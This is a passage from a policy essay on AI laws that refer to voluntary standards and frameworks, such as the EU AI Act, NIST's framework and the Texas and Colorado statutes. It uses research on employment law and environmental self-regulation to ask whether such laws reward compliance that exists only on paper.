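American legislators have mostly pointed to existing frameworks, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 relies on standards written to fit the law. Under Article 40, a high-risk system that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's *Official Journal*. These standards are voluntary, but a company that does not follow them must show by other means that it complies with the law.

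This avoids much of the Texas problem, because officials check whether the standard covers the law's requirements before it has any legal effect. But it causes delays. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their 2025 deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. Cooley reported in April 2026 that EU institutions were considering deadlines in 2027 and 2028, and Goodwin refers to a political agreement on a delay in May 2026.

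The route has moved faster for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025, and developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The law applies to all of them, so Meta has the same legal duties but can't rely on the code to show that it meets them.

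### When courts accept the paperwork

Lauren Edelman's research on employment law is the main reason to worry that laws that refer to voluntary guidance reward paperwork. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, American employers created anti-discrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. The Act did not define these as compliance. Personnel professionals and lawyers promoted them, they became normal, and judges then began to treat them as signs that an employer was obeying the law.

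Edelman and four colleagues tested this account in *When Organizations Rule* (2011) by coding 1,024 randomly selected federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They distinguished between judges who only mentioned such a structure, judges who considered it relevant, and judges who deferred to it, accepting its existence without asking whether it worked. Deference became more common over time. It was most likely when the person suing had little power and when the case turned on features of the organisation that a judge could not observe directly.

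Both conditions could easily occur in AI cases. A rejected job applicant has much less money than the company that rejected her, and it is far easier for a judge to read a risk policy than to work out whether an algorithm discriminates. The comparison is limited because most disputes settle before a judge writes an opinion, and the sample ends long before anyone sued over modern AI. The punitive damages cases also show that courts sometimes look beyond compliance with a standard. Still, Edelman's findings give strong reason to doubt that judges will reliably tell a working AI programme from one that exists only on paper.

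### When companies keep their promises

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied a programme that closely resembles the Texas defence. Under its Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. For their 2010 article, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, they tracked, from 1993 to 2003, American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act to see which of those that had committed to policing themselves improved.

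Facilities were more likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

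The facilities chose to take part, so those that improved may have differed from the rest in ways the data did not capture. Pollution is also easier to inspect than the fairness of a hiring tool. But the study has an official record of whether organisations did what they had promised, which research on AI guidance mostly lacks.

By that standard, the state AI laws provide very little surveillance. In Texas, the attorney general's special power to demand information about an AI system begins with a consumer's complaint, and people often don't know that an AI system was involved in a decision about them. Colorado's legislature budgeted $46,190 for enforcing its new law in the first year, assuming the work would require the equivalent of 0.4 additional full-time employees. If Short and Toffel's results apply here, a legal reward for having a framework will mostly help companies that would have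 behaved well anyway.

### How to measure the effect of a reference

Neither Edelman nor Short and Toffel measured whether more organisations adopt a framework after a law refers to it. The most direct way to measure this would be to count adopters before and after the law takes effect, in states with such a law and in similar states without one. Suppose 10% of companies in both Texas and the comparison states used NIST's AI framework in 2025, and that by 2027 the share had risen to 18% in Texas and 15% in the comparison states. The law's effect would be about three percentage points, because the other five points of Texas's increase would probably have happened without it.

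The AI laws provide poor material for such a study so far. A court issued an order affecting Colorado's duty before its start date, though companies may have prepared for it. The Texas law has been in force for only 11 months. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO data on which companies cite NIST's framework cover a single point in time and could at best serve as a baseline. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 offers a longer record. It gives companies a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if they follow a recognised cybersecurity framework, including NIST's. Even there, counting the companies that cite a framework would show only that they had adopted it on paper. The number and severity of breaches would be a better measure.

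### A cheap reward or a shelter?

Legislators have good reasons to refer to a framework instead of writing their own technical rules. The framework is already written, companies can use one programme in several states, and a small firm can scale it down. Referring to the "latest version", as Colorado's 2024 act did, also keeps the law up to date without a new vote.

When a law refers to a voluntary framework, whoever edits the framework can change what the law requires. After the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, companies covered by Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination would have been held to whatever version NIST produced, even though no Colorado legislator had approved it.

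The more serious objection is that a company may gain legal protection just by producing documents. The risk in Texas is modest, because the law prohibits so little and the company must have discovered the violation. The risk is greater with the bills Fryc describes in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont, which would protect companies from product liability suits by people injured by AI systems. Under these bills, a developer would have to test its system and send the attorney general a data sheet that includes the results of adversarial testing. A company that merely uses the system would qualify by having a risk management framework that incorporates outside standards.

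The requirement for developers is much better than the other, because an outsider can compare test results with what the system later does. If the sepsis hospital sought protection under such a law, it would have to produce its framework, but nobody would have to ask whether it had run the model on its own patients.
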